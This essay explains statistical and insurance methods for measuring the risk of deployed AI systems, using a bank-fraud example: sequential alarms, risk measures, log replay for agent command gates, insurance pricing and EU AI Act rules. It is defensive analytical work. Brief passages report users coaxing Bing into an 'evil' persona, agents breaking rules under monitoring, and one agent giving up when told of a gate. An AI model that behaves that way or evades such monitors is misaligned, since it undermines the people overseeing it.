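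In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200, and its average loss passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the checked answers. Better second models led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 with the most accurate one. In a test on images with increasing amounts of random noise, the delay after crossing the limit fell from about 200 steps to 160. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a bank that would have to halt payments at every alarm.

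Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch. If p is 0.001 for ten months and then jumps to 0.004, the average takes another five months to pass 0.002. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The usual measure of false alarms is then the average time between them instead of the chance of ever having one.

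The guarantee covers false alarms but not the speed of detection. It requires that losses have a known maximum and that cases be independent, and fraudsters who copy each other's successes would violate independence. The bank must also investigate a fair sample of payments, and the payments that customers complain about are not a fair sample. The method makes no assumption about how the distribution changes, so it can detect shifts caused by deployment as well as external ones, but it can't distinguish between them.

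### How many frauds a warning takes

To see how fast any monitor could be, suppose the bank knows that p is either 0.001 or 0.004. It can use a likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The ratio starts at 1. Each fraud multiplies it by 4, because fraud is four times as likely under the higher value, and each harmless use multiplies it by 0.996/0.999, or about 0.997. The bank raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If p is 0.001, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the bank checks the ratio.

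If p is really 0.004, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.004 × log 4 + 0.996 × log 0.997 ≈ 0.00255 per use.

The log of the ratio has to reach log 20, which is about 3, so the test needs at least 3/0.00255, or about 1,200, uses on average. That many uses should include four or five frauds. The last fraud usually pushes the ratio well past 20, so the actual average is closer to 1,370 uses and five or six frauds. The table gives the corresponding minimum for other values.

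| New value of p | Average uses needed, at least | Frauds expected in those uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 7,700 | 15.5 |
| 0.004 | 1,200 | 4.7 |
| 0.010 | 210 | 2.1 |

Every harmless use lowers the ratio, so only a fraud can trigger the alarm. For p = 0.004, the alarm can't come before the third fraud, because two frauds raise the ratio to at most 16. Detecting a rarer harm doesn't take fewer harmful events. Telling a rate of four in a million from one in a million again takes four or five, over about 1.2 million uses.

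A real monitor would usually do worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that Wald's test requires the relevant distributions to be known, but the bank doesn't know in advance how far p will rise. Banks that use the same system could pool their records so that most of them were warned before they suffered a fraud, but the warning would still take the same total number of frauds. That is tolerable for ordinary fraud. If a single event could close the bank, or do far worse, a warning that takes five events would come too late.

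### Inferring risk from hidden states

One response is to track something that changes before the losses do. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, assumes the world is in one of a few hidden states and keeps a running probability for each. For the bank, the states might be "normal" and "under attack". A language model reads the latest evidence and estimates the probability of each state, and a formula combines these estimates with the probabilities carried over from the day before. If the carried-over probability of an attack is 10% and the language model's estimate is 70%, the combined figure is 21%. Giving the language model half weight lowers it to about 15%.

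The risk measure multiplies three quantities:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + drift) × ES.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled to be 0 when one state is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between today's probabilities and yesterday's. The expected shortfall (ES), at the 95% level over the last 60 trading days, is the average of the three worst days. The table shows three days at the bank, with no drift on the first.

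| Day | Chance of an attack | Uncertainty | Drift | Belief-at-Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 × ES |
| 2 | 40% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.27 × ES |
| 3 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.15 × ES |

On day 2 the measure nearly triples, which is a useful warning if no losses have arrived yet. On day 3 the bank is almost sure that it is under attack, and the measure falls by almost 90% unless recent losses have already pushed ES up. Once the bank is completely certain, the measure is zero. Dixon intends it to capture the risk of acting on doubtful beliefs, not the risk of loss, but also warns that a confident system with a wrong model can be very risky. The formula gives such a system a low score, so the bank should look at the three quantities separately.

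The only test used US share prices from 2021 to 2025, with four market states ranging from optimism to crisis. The measure peaked between March and June 2025, during turmoil over tariffs and a conflict between Israel and Iran. The timing is plausible, but Dixon did not test whether high values predict later losses, and the language model may have learned about those events in training. Dixon also fixed the states and the chances of moving between them beforehand. In the general theory, a system's actions can change the state of the world, but in this experiment the portfolio could not affect the market.

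*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) is a framework for inferring where a risk comes from. It estimates four hidden risk states using only an AI system's inputs and outputs: one each for the system's data, hardware and model, and one for fast changes in how the system and its surroundings interact. At each step, CENTRY predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the real one is, updates the hidden states and restricts any component whose risk rating is too high.

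In the paper's example, an assistant tells a doctor that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. CENTRY had assigned a 4% probability to such a confident, unsourced answer, so it flags the answer as surprising. It puts the chance of elevated risk at 98% for the data, 1% for the hardware and 4% for the model. It then switches off an unreliable source and makes the assistant check two approved ones. Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers to illustrate the method, which they have not yet tested in experiments.

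They do prove more than two dozen theorems, each under stated assumptions. One says that the ratings converge to the true risks, but it assumes that the estimates of the hidden states converge to the true states, which is most of what a user would want to know. Another is more practical:

P(true risk above its limit) ≤ P(rating above its limit) + P(true risk above its limit while the rating is not).

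The bank can control the first probability on the right by acting on the ratings. The second is the probability of missing a danger. To estimate it, the bank needs cases in which the danger was real, and it has few or none for rare harms.

This scheme also doesn't account well for fraudsters. If they learn to exploit the payment system, its data, hardware and model may not change. CENTRY might register the change in fraudsters' behavior in its fast state, or wrongly attribute it to one of the three components. Banerjee and Raju say the framework covers a system's surroundings only indirectly, and they plan to add them.

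### Should tomorrow's estimate agree with today's?

An estimate that changes every day may also lead the bank to regret today's choice tomorrow, even if it learns nothing unexpected. Suppose it must choose between systems A and B, and will find out tomorrow whether an attack is under way. The chance of an attack is 10%. The table gives p and, in brackets, ES at 99%.

| System | If there is an attack | If there is none | Judged today |
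|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 (M) | 0 (0) | 0.005 (0.5M) |
| B | 0.01 (M) | 0.0001 (0.01M) | 0.00109 (0.109M) |

A will be judged no riskier than B tomorrow, whether or not there is an attack. If there is one, both will have an ES of M, and if there isn't, A will be less risky. Yet A is judged more than four times as risky as B today. This violates time consistency, which requires that an option be judged no riskier than another today if it will be judged no riskier tomorrow in every case. ES is therefore not time-consistent, even though it is coherent.

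A nested risk measure makes the bank consistent by working backwards. The bank first calculates tomorrow's ES in each case, then takes the ES of those figures. Both systems have a 10% chance of an ES of M tomorrow, which more than covers the worst 1%, so today's figure is M for both. But the figures no longer reflect that fraud is almost five times as likely with A. Rojas and Lee (2025) point out in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that nested measures are also hard to interpret.

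Rojas and Lee want a risk measure for AI systems that never stop learning. They require that the system can calculate its risk from a limited memory, and that new observations never stop affecting its assessments and behaviour. A measure of the total result at a fixed date fails because it leaves out everything after that date. If the date is infinitely far off, the measure needs unlimited memory. Rojas and Lee's ergodic risk measures use only a recent stretch of observations and do not enforce time consistency. One example is the long-run average of the ES at each step.

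They overstate the case against nested measures when they argue that time consistency stops new information from changing which option looks riskier. Expected loss is time-consistent, and it can rank A above B after one piece of news and below B after another. Time consistency restricts only how today's ranking relates to tomorrow's possible rankings. Nested measures are hard to use in practice because they require a model of everything the bank might learn, and the bank has no model of how fraudsters will respond.

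The test was a toy problem with two states. One gave a reward of about −0.7 each time, and the other gave about −1.0 or −0.2 with equal probability, so it was better on average but worse in its bad half. The program favored the second state when it was set to weight mainly the average reward, and switched to the first when the researchers set it to be more risk-averse. In another run, the researchers changed the rewards twice, at fixed times, so the shifts were external. After each change, the program found the state with the better expected shortfall (ES).

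Rojas and Lee suggest assuming that a program that chooses its own actions can reach every state from every other. Early disasters then have no effect on the long-run average, because the program always recovers. A bank that has closed after a fraud can't reopen, so the long-run average suits recoverable losses much better than irreversible ones.

### Changing a system that is already running

The bank will also want to change its system, for example by adding a stricter check or a newer model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, ask how much an organisation can learn about such a change from the logs it already has. They replay each logged session and find the first point at which the new version would have acted differently. There are three possibilities:

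- The new version acts the same throughout, so the logged outcome still holds.
- The new version stops the session. The harm up to that point is in the log, and the organisation declares how it values the stop.
- The new version carries on differently, and the log contains nothing about what would have followed.

Without further evidence, a session that would continue differently is unsettled, meaning it could end in harm or not. The probability of harm, p, therefore lies between the share of sessions known to end in harm and that share plus the share of unsettled sessions. Suppose 9,000 of the bank's 10,000 logged payments would go exactly as before, including 9 fraudulent approvals, and the other 1,000 would continue differently. Then p is between 0.0009 and 0.1009, and ES at 99% is between 0.09M and M. The upper limit on ES reaches M once 1% of payments are unsettled, so even a small change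 in behaviour can make the log almost useless for estimating extreme losses.

Long sessions make this worse because the agent can diverge at each step. When Zhao and colleagues let an agent take up to 40 steps, the share of sessions that would go as before fell from 77% to 57%, and the bounds on harm widened to between 4.3% and 47.3%. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged sessions, so the old log could not be used to estimate its risk.

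The main experiment used 7,200 logged sessions of an agent running commands in a closed test environment, where harm meant breaking a rule. A second model scored each command's risk. The proposed change was a gate that refuses high-scoring commands and lets the agent try again. A gate would pass if harm was at most 25% and enough tasks succeeded.

| Gate | Sessions with a refusal | Harm, from the log alone | Harm, with reruns | Harm in live use |
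|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 14% | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Stricter | 41% | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case. The researchers had saved the state of the environment before each high-scoring command, so they could rerun only the unresolved sessions from that point. The reruns led to the same decisions as live use: reject the looser gate and approve the stricter one. Once the log existed, the reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. Because they happen in a closed environment, reruns also avoid the real losses that a likelihood-ratio test requires.

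How tightly the method can bound harm depends on what the organisation recorded. For a gate that ends the session, the log could rule out harm above 6.4% if it showed when each harm occurred, but only harm above 15.9% if it showed just whether harm occurred. The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the change in advance. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, it gave up in 181 of 400 sessions, more often than the replay had predicted.

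The first assumption is the harder one to accept in the bank's case. Reweighting old records, replaying them, and rerunning from saved states all leave out how fraudsters respond to the new check.

### Do near misses predict disasters?

If waiting for losses is too costly, the bank can count near misses, such as fraudulent payments that the system approved but a clerk stopped in time. Suppose near misses occur in 10% of uses and 1% of them end in a loss, so p, the probability of a loss per use, is 0.001. If the near-miss rate rises to 40%, a likelihood-ratio test can detect the change after about ten uses, instead of the 1,200 needed when counting only losses, and probably no fraud gets through in that time.

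This works only if the share of near misses that end in a loss stays at 1%. If the clerks lose practice and that share rises to 4%, p quadruples while the near-miss rate doesn't change. To detect this from real cases, the bank would have to follow about 116 near misses on average, of which four or five would end in a loss, the same number of frauds as before. The near-miss count can also make the risk look higher than it is, because it rises when clerks become better at noticing fraud.

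If a loss can occur only after a near miss, the probability of a loss can't exceed the probability of a near miss, however that share changes. This limit is loose, at 10% in this example, but the bank can check it even if no fraud has occurred.

Zhao and colleagues' results give some evidence that a warning sign can be informative. Without any gate, 34% of sessions broke a rule. The looser gate would have interrupted 14% of sessions, and about 70% of those had their first violation at or after the flagged command. For the stricter gate, which flags more commands, the figure was about 60%. High scores were clearly linked to harm, but some of the flagged commands were themselves violations, so the score was partly detecting harm in progress rather than predicting it. The harm was also common, and the environment did not adapt.

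There is much less evidence on rare, severe harm. Banerjee and Raju propose logging near misses automatically, but they ran no experiments, so they can't show which ones matter. They warn that a surprising answer may be harmless and a harmful one may look routine. Scores that measure the probability of a particular harmful answer, like those used to forecast rare failures, are more directly tied to that answer than surprise is, but they don't measure how often it leads to a disaster. Zhang and colleagues' correction can't make up for the missing evidence either, because it relies on cases with known outcomes. If no disaster has occurred, those cases can reveal false alarms but not missed disasters.

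The bank can measure part of the missing link directly by sending its clerks fake frauds and counting how many they stop. This costs no money and can reveal a loss of skill before real fraudsters exploit it, if the clerks can't recognise the fakes. For a catastrophe that would spread through many institutions, each institution could run a similar drill on its own safeguards. Multiplying the failure rates would still underestimate the risk if the safeguards tend to fail together, and separate drills can't show how often they do.

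## How do insurers and regulators put a figure on such risks?

A bank that can't rule out a large loss from its payment system can pay an insurer to bear it. The insurer has to set a price, and a regulator has to measure the risk to decide how strictly to supervise the system. Both have to work with the same shifting distribution of losses as the bank, and an insurance contract can change that distribution further.

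### Why insurers need many separate losses

Insurance works best when losses come from many similar cases and are largely independent. Having many similar cases lets insurers use past claims to estimate future ones, and independence makes it unlikely that most customers will have large losses in the same year.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI error. The table shows how its total payments depend on the cause of the errors.

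| Cause of the losses | Average total per year | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes at each firm | $100 million | about $130 million |
| 90% separate mistakes, 10% a shared flaw that hits every firm at once | $100 million | about $1.1 billion |
| Only the shared flaw | $100 million | $10 billion |

Moving a tenth of the risk to a shared flaw leaves the average loss unchanged but makes expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, more than eight times as large. The insurer has to hold capital for those years, and it passes the cost on to its customers.

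Shared flaws are a realistic worry. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80% of deployments depend on models from three companies. Spreading the 10,000 firms evenly over three developers with independent flaws would cut the largest loss to a third. But such a loss would be three times as likely, so ES at 99% would hardly change. The flaws also may not be independent, since some attacks work on many models and many agents connect to other software in the same way. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a similar warning from research by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen.

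Feedback between agents undermines the assumptions that failures are independent and that past records are a guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts while answering other people, which made the character easier to bring out. Each failure made the next more likely, so records from before the loop began would have been a poor guide to what followed.

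Old claims also lose relevance because the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy.

Some evidence is reassuring. By their estimate, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the largest losses are growing, which matters more for an insurer's capital than a falling rate of small ones. No shared flaw or feedback loop has yet caused a major insured loss, and many developers keep another company's model as a backup.

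### Exclusions and small limits

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, published clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI (National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*).

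Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout as limited. Filing a clause lets an insurer use it later, and AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that did not mention AI. Insurers had therefore taken on the risk without pricing it. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which benefits if firms see a gap in their cover, but the limited rollout of exclusions fits this account.

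Insurers sell dedicated cover for AI risks, but the limits are low. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the billions in cover that the largest developers want are not available anywhere (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). aicentral quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But they can't price the failure of a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

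Some dedicated policies apply only to a declared model used for a declared purpose. This keeps the insured cases comparable, because a bank that changes its system loses its cover. The insurer is still exposed to fraudsters, who can change their behaviour while the model stays the same.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, which governments would have to pay for. Insurance prices are therefore a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A policy with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether the loss is $50 million or $50 billion, so its premium doesn't depend on how likely the larger loss is.

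### Turning tests into a premium

Because claims records are short and soon out of date, Trout and colleagues propose using tests of the insured system. In simplified form, their formula is

premium = (loss per failure × failures per use × number of uses × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

The adjustments are for the system's design, the industry, and the chance that many customers have losses at once.

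Suppose the bank makes 100,000 payments a year, each fraudulent approval costs $10,000, and tests put the probability of a fraudulent approval, p, at 0.001 per payment. The expected loss is $1 million a year. With multipliers of 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for finance and 1.5 for shared failures, and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $1.8 million. If fraudsters respond to the launch by raising p to 0.004, the insurer should expect to pay $4 million a year. Trout and colleagues suggest tracking how much each customer uses AI, but that would not reveal the higher risk here because the number of payments has not changed. They also recommend repeating the tests, which would help only if the new tests included the payments that fraudsters now send.

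The adjustment for shared failures is the hardest to set. The first two rows in the table of 10,000 firms have the same expected loss but require very different amounts of capital, and test results for a single customer can't show which row applies.

Insurers have previously priced a new technology with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put the figure at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. Their success is good evidence that inspectors and engineers can estimate rare failures of machinery, but weaker evidence about AI agents, which change within months and attract people who look for their weaknesses.

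### Insurance changes behaviour too

Moral hazard is people's tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. When this happens, the risk contract itself changes the distribution of outcomes, much as launching an AI system does.

Suppose careful checks cost the bank 0.001M per payment and keep p at 0.001. Without them, p is 0.004. An uninsured bank spends 0.001M to avoid an expected loss of 0.003M, so it checks. A fully insured bank saves money by not checking. If the insurer sets its price from the bank's old records, it charges about 0.001M per payment and pays out 0.004M on average.

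Insurers usually leave part of each loss with the customer. If the bank bears a share s, checking saves it 0.003M × s, which exceeds the cost of checking when s is above one third. The insurer can also require the checks and inspect them. Either remedy also helps with adverse selection, a related problem in which a single price for all banks attracts careless banks and drives away careful ones.

Leaving part of the loss with the bank does not restrain criminals. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurance can encourage attacks, for example if criminals expect an insured victim to pay a ransom. But they also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' security requirements may explain part of the gap, but firms that buy insurance may also have already been more careful.

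### A price for each action

An annual premium gives an AI agent no reason to avoid a particular risky payment. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging for each action before the agent takes it. The charge, or toll, is

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default).

Here ρ is a risk measure. The safe default is a less committing action with the same purpose, and the contract fixes this action in advance. For paying an invoice, the default is to draft the payment for a human to approve. If the difference is negative, the toll is zero.

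Chen requires a time-consistent measure, which rules out applying ES afresh at each step, and mainly uses

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γL)].

The table uses γ = 5/M, and a higher γ gives large losses more weight. At launch, a clerk who reviews the system's drafts stops 80% of the frauds the system would have approved. In the last row, the clerk is out of practice and stops only 40%.

| Situation | p if the system pays | p if a clerk must approve | Toll |
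|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.022M |
| Fraudsters have responded | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.070M |
| Fraudsters have responded and clerks have lost practice | 0.004 | 0.0024 | 0.032M |

At launch, the toll is about 27 times the difference in expected loss, because the measure gives so much weight to a loss of M. Paying automatically is no safer in the third row than in the second, but the toll falls by more than half because the safe default it is compared with has become three times as dangerous.

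To calculate a toll, the insurer and the bank must agree on the safe default, the risk measure, what the agent will do afterwards, which actions to count together, and which models of the world to consider. They then need the distribution of losses for both choices, but each payment shows the result of only one. Chen suggests using simulators, causal models or old logs. The bank could also send randomly chosen payments to clerks and compare the two groups, but the estimates would be rough because, with the figures at launch, 10,000 payments in each group would produce only about ten fraudulent approvals in one group and two in the other.

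Chen also gives the agent a budget. Before each action, a program compares a cautious upper estimate of the toll with the amount left. If the budget is M and each estimate is 0.03M, the agent can take 33 actions before the program blocks it, switches to the default or asks a human. Chen proves that the total true toll stays within the budget with a chosen probability, as long as the upper estimates are valid for all actions at once. This doesn't guarantee better outcomes, because an agent that avoids one action with a high toll may choose something worse elsewhere.

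An operator might try to pay less by splitting a large action into small ones. Chen prevents this by basing the toll on total exposure. If the toll for a total exposure of E is E², one action with an exposure of 10 costs 100, and ten actions with an exposure of 1 each cost 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19, which is also 100. But if the operator can divide the work equally between two companies that the insurer treats separately, each has an exposure of 5 and pays 25, so the total falls to 50. The contract therefore has to combine the exposure of related companies.

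### Compared with what?

The sum of the tolls leaves out part of the launch's risk. In the second row of the table, fraudsters have already responded, so they threaten the payment whatever the agent chooses. The launch caused their response, but no single payment did, so no toll includes it.

Tolls can also count the same harm twice. In a German petrol market with two stations, this comparison makes each owner responsible for the whole rise in margins, because margins rose only when both adopted the pricing software. Chen accepts that other ways of dividing the risk are also valid. A Shapley-style rule, for example, averages over the possible orders of adoption and would give each owner half.

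For the risk of a whole deployment, the natural comparison is a world without it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, start from the state of the world when an agent becomes available and ask how good the future would be, on average, if nobody deployed it. They call this the baseline value, V₀. Their second reference point, the orthogonal value V⊥, is the average value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, it might be a random arrangement of the blocks. An agent whose average result is V is η-catastrophic if

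V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥).

So η is roughly the share of the world's good things that the agent destroys, including things people would have gone on to build. In one of the paper's examples, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent with a value of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

The definition distinguishes a disaster from a disappointing result, but V is an average, so an agent can score well despite a small chance of ruin. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of reducing the world to the orthogonal value and otherwise improves it by 2%. Its average result is 0.99 × 1.02 × 7.8, or about 7.88, so it counts as beneficial.

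Another difficulty is that earlier AI use may have changed the baseline. Suppose the bank replaces its first AI system, for which p is 0.004, with one for which p is 0.0035.

| What the second system is compared with | p in that case | Change in expected loss per payment |
|---|---|---|
| The first system keeps running | 0.004 | −0.0005M |
| Today's clerks, who are out of practice, take over | 0.003 | +0.0005M |
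| Clerks, if the bank had never used AI | 0.002 | +0.0015M |

All three comparisons can be correct. The first two help the bank decide what to do now, and the third shows whether AI has made its payments riskier overall. The baseline can worsen even if clerks soon regain their skill, because the bank may have dismissed some of them or fraudsters may have learned new methods.

Resetting the baseline for each new system can hide a long decline. If each of ten successive agents leaves the next with a baseline 10% lower, and V⊥ is 0, none of them is worse than 0.1-catastrophic, but together they destroy 65% of the original value. Keeping the original baseline would reveal this, but someone would have to estimate the value of a world that no longer exists.

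A report by the insurer Allianz Commercial uses the term "AI-dependency loss" for damage that something other than AI causes but that lasts longer or costs more because of reliance on AI (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). If a power cut stops a bank's AI-run payment system and the bank has too few clerks to take over, the insurer may record the claim as a power cut.

### What the European Union requires

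The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others it treats as high-risk. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no official method for calculating this risk, although companies must often assess their own systems. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest figure.

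One choice is the event whose probability the company reports. Suppose each interaction with a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. Over a million independent interactions, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A company could truthfully report either the chance of harm per interaction or the chance of any harm over a million interactions. Even the second figure is incomplete if the interactions are not independent. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model has a flaw that harms one user in 1,000, and otherwise it harms nobody. The chance of harm per interaction is one in a million, and the chance of any harm over a million interactions is about 0.1%, but if harm occurs, it affects about 1,000 people. A regulator, like an insurer, therefore needs the distribution of total harm in a year.

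Another choice is how to treat missing data. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if a company uses the share of harmful cases in its records as the probability of harm, it has a reason to keep few records. The table shows three estimates of that probability from a record with no harmful cases. The middle estimate starts by treating every probability as equally likely.

| Recorded uses, none harmful | Share observed | Estimate with a prior | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
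|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

If regulators required the upper limit, companies would have a reason to collect more data. Gasiola and colleagues prefer estimates under several interpretations, which would also make risk hacking harder.

Severity is also hard to quantify, because many of the rights the Act protects have no market price. An EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred, but there is no similar figure for damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead of pricing them. They also argue that the Act implicitly considers severity first and probability second. That order suits catastrophic risk better than multiplying the two, because a tiny and very uncertain probability can't cancel out an enormous harm.

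Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must complete the chapter's risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats model evaluation as work that continues throughout a model's life, and its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

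The continuous part matters most when the environment responds. If fraudsters quadruple p between two versions of a model, the developer has made no deployment decision that would prompt a new assessment. The safety chapter also covers only models, not the systems other companies build with them, so the first evidence of the change may be in the bank's loss records, which the developer may never see.
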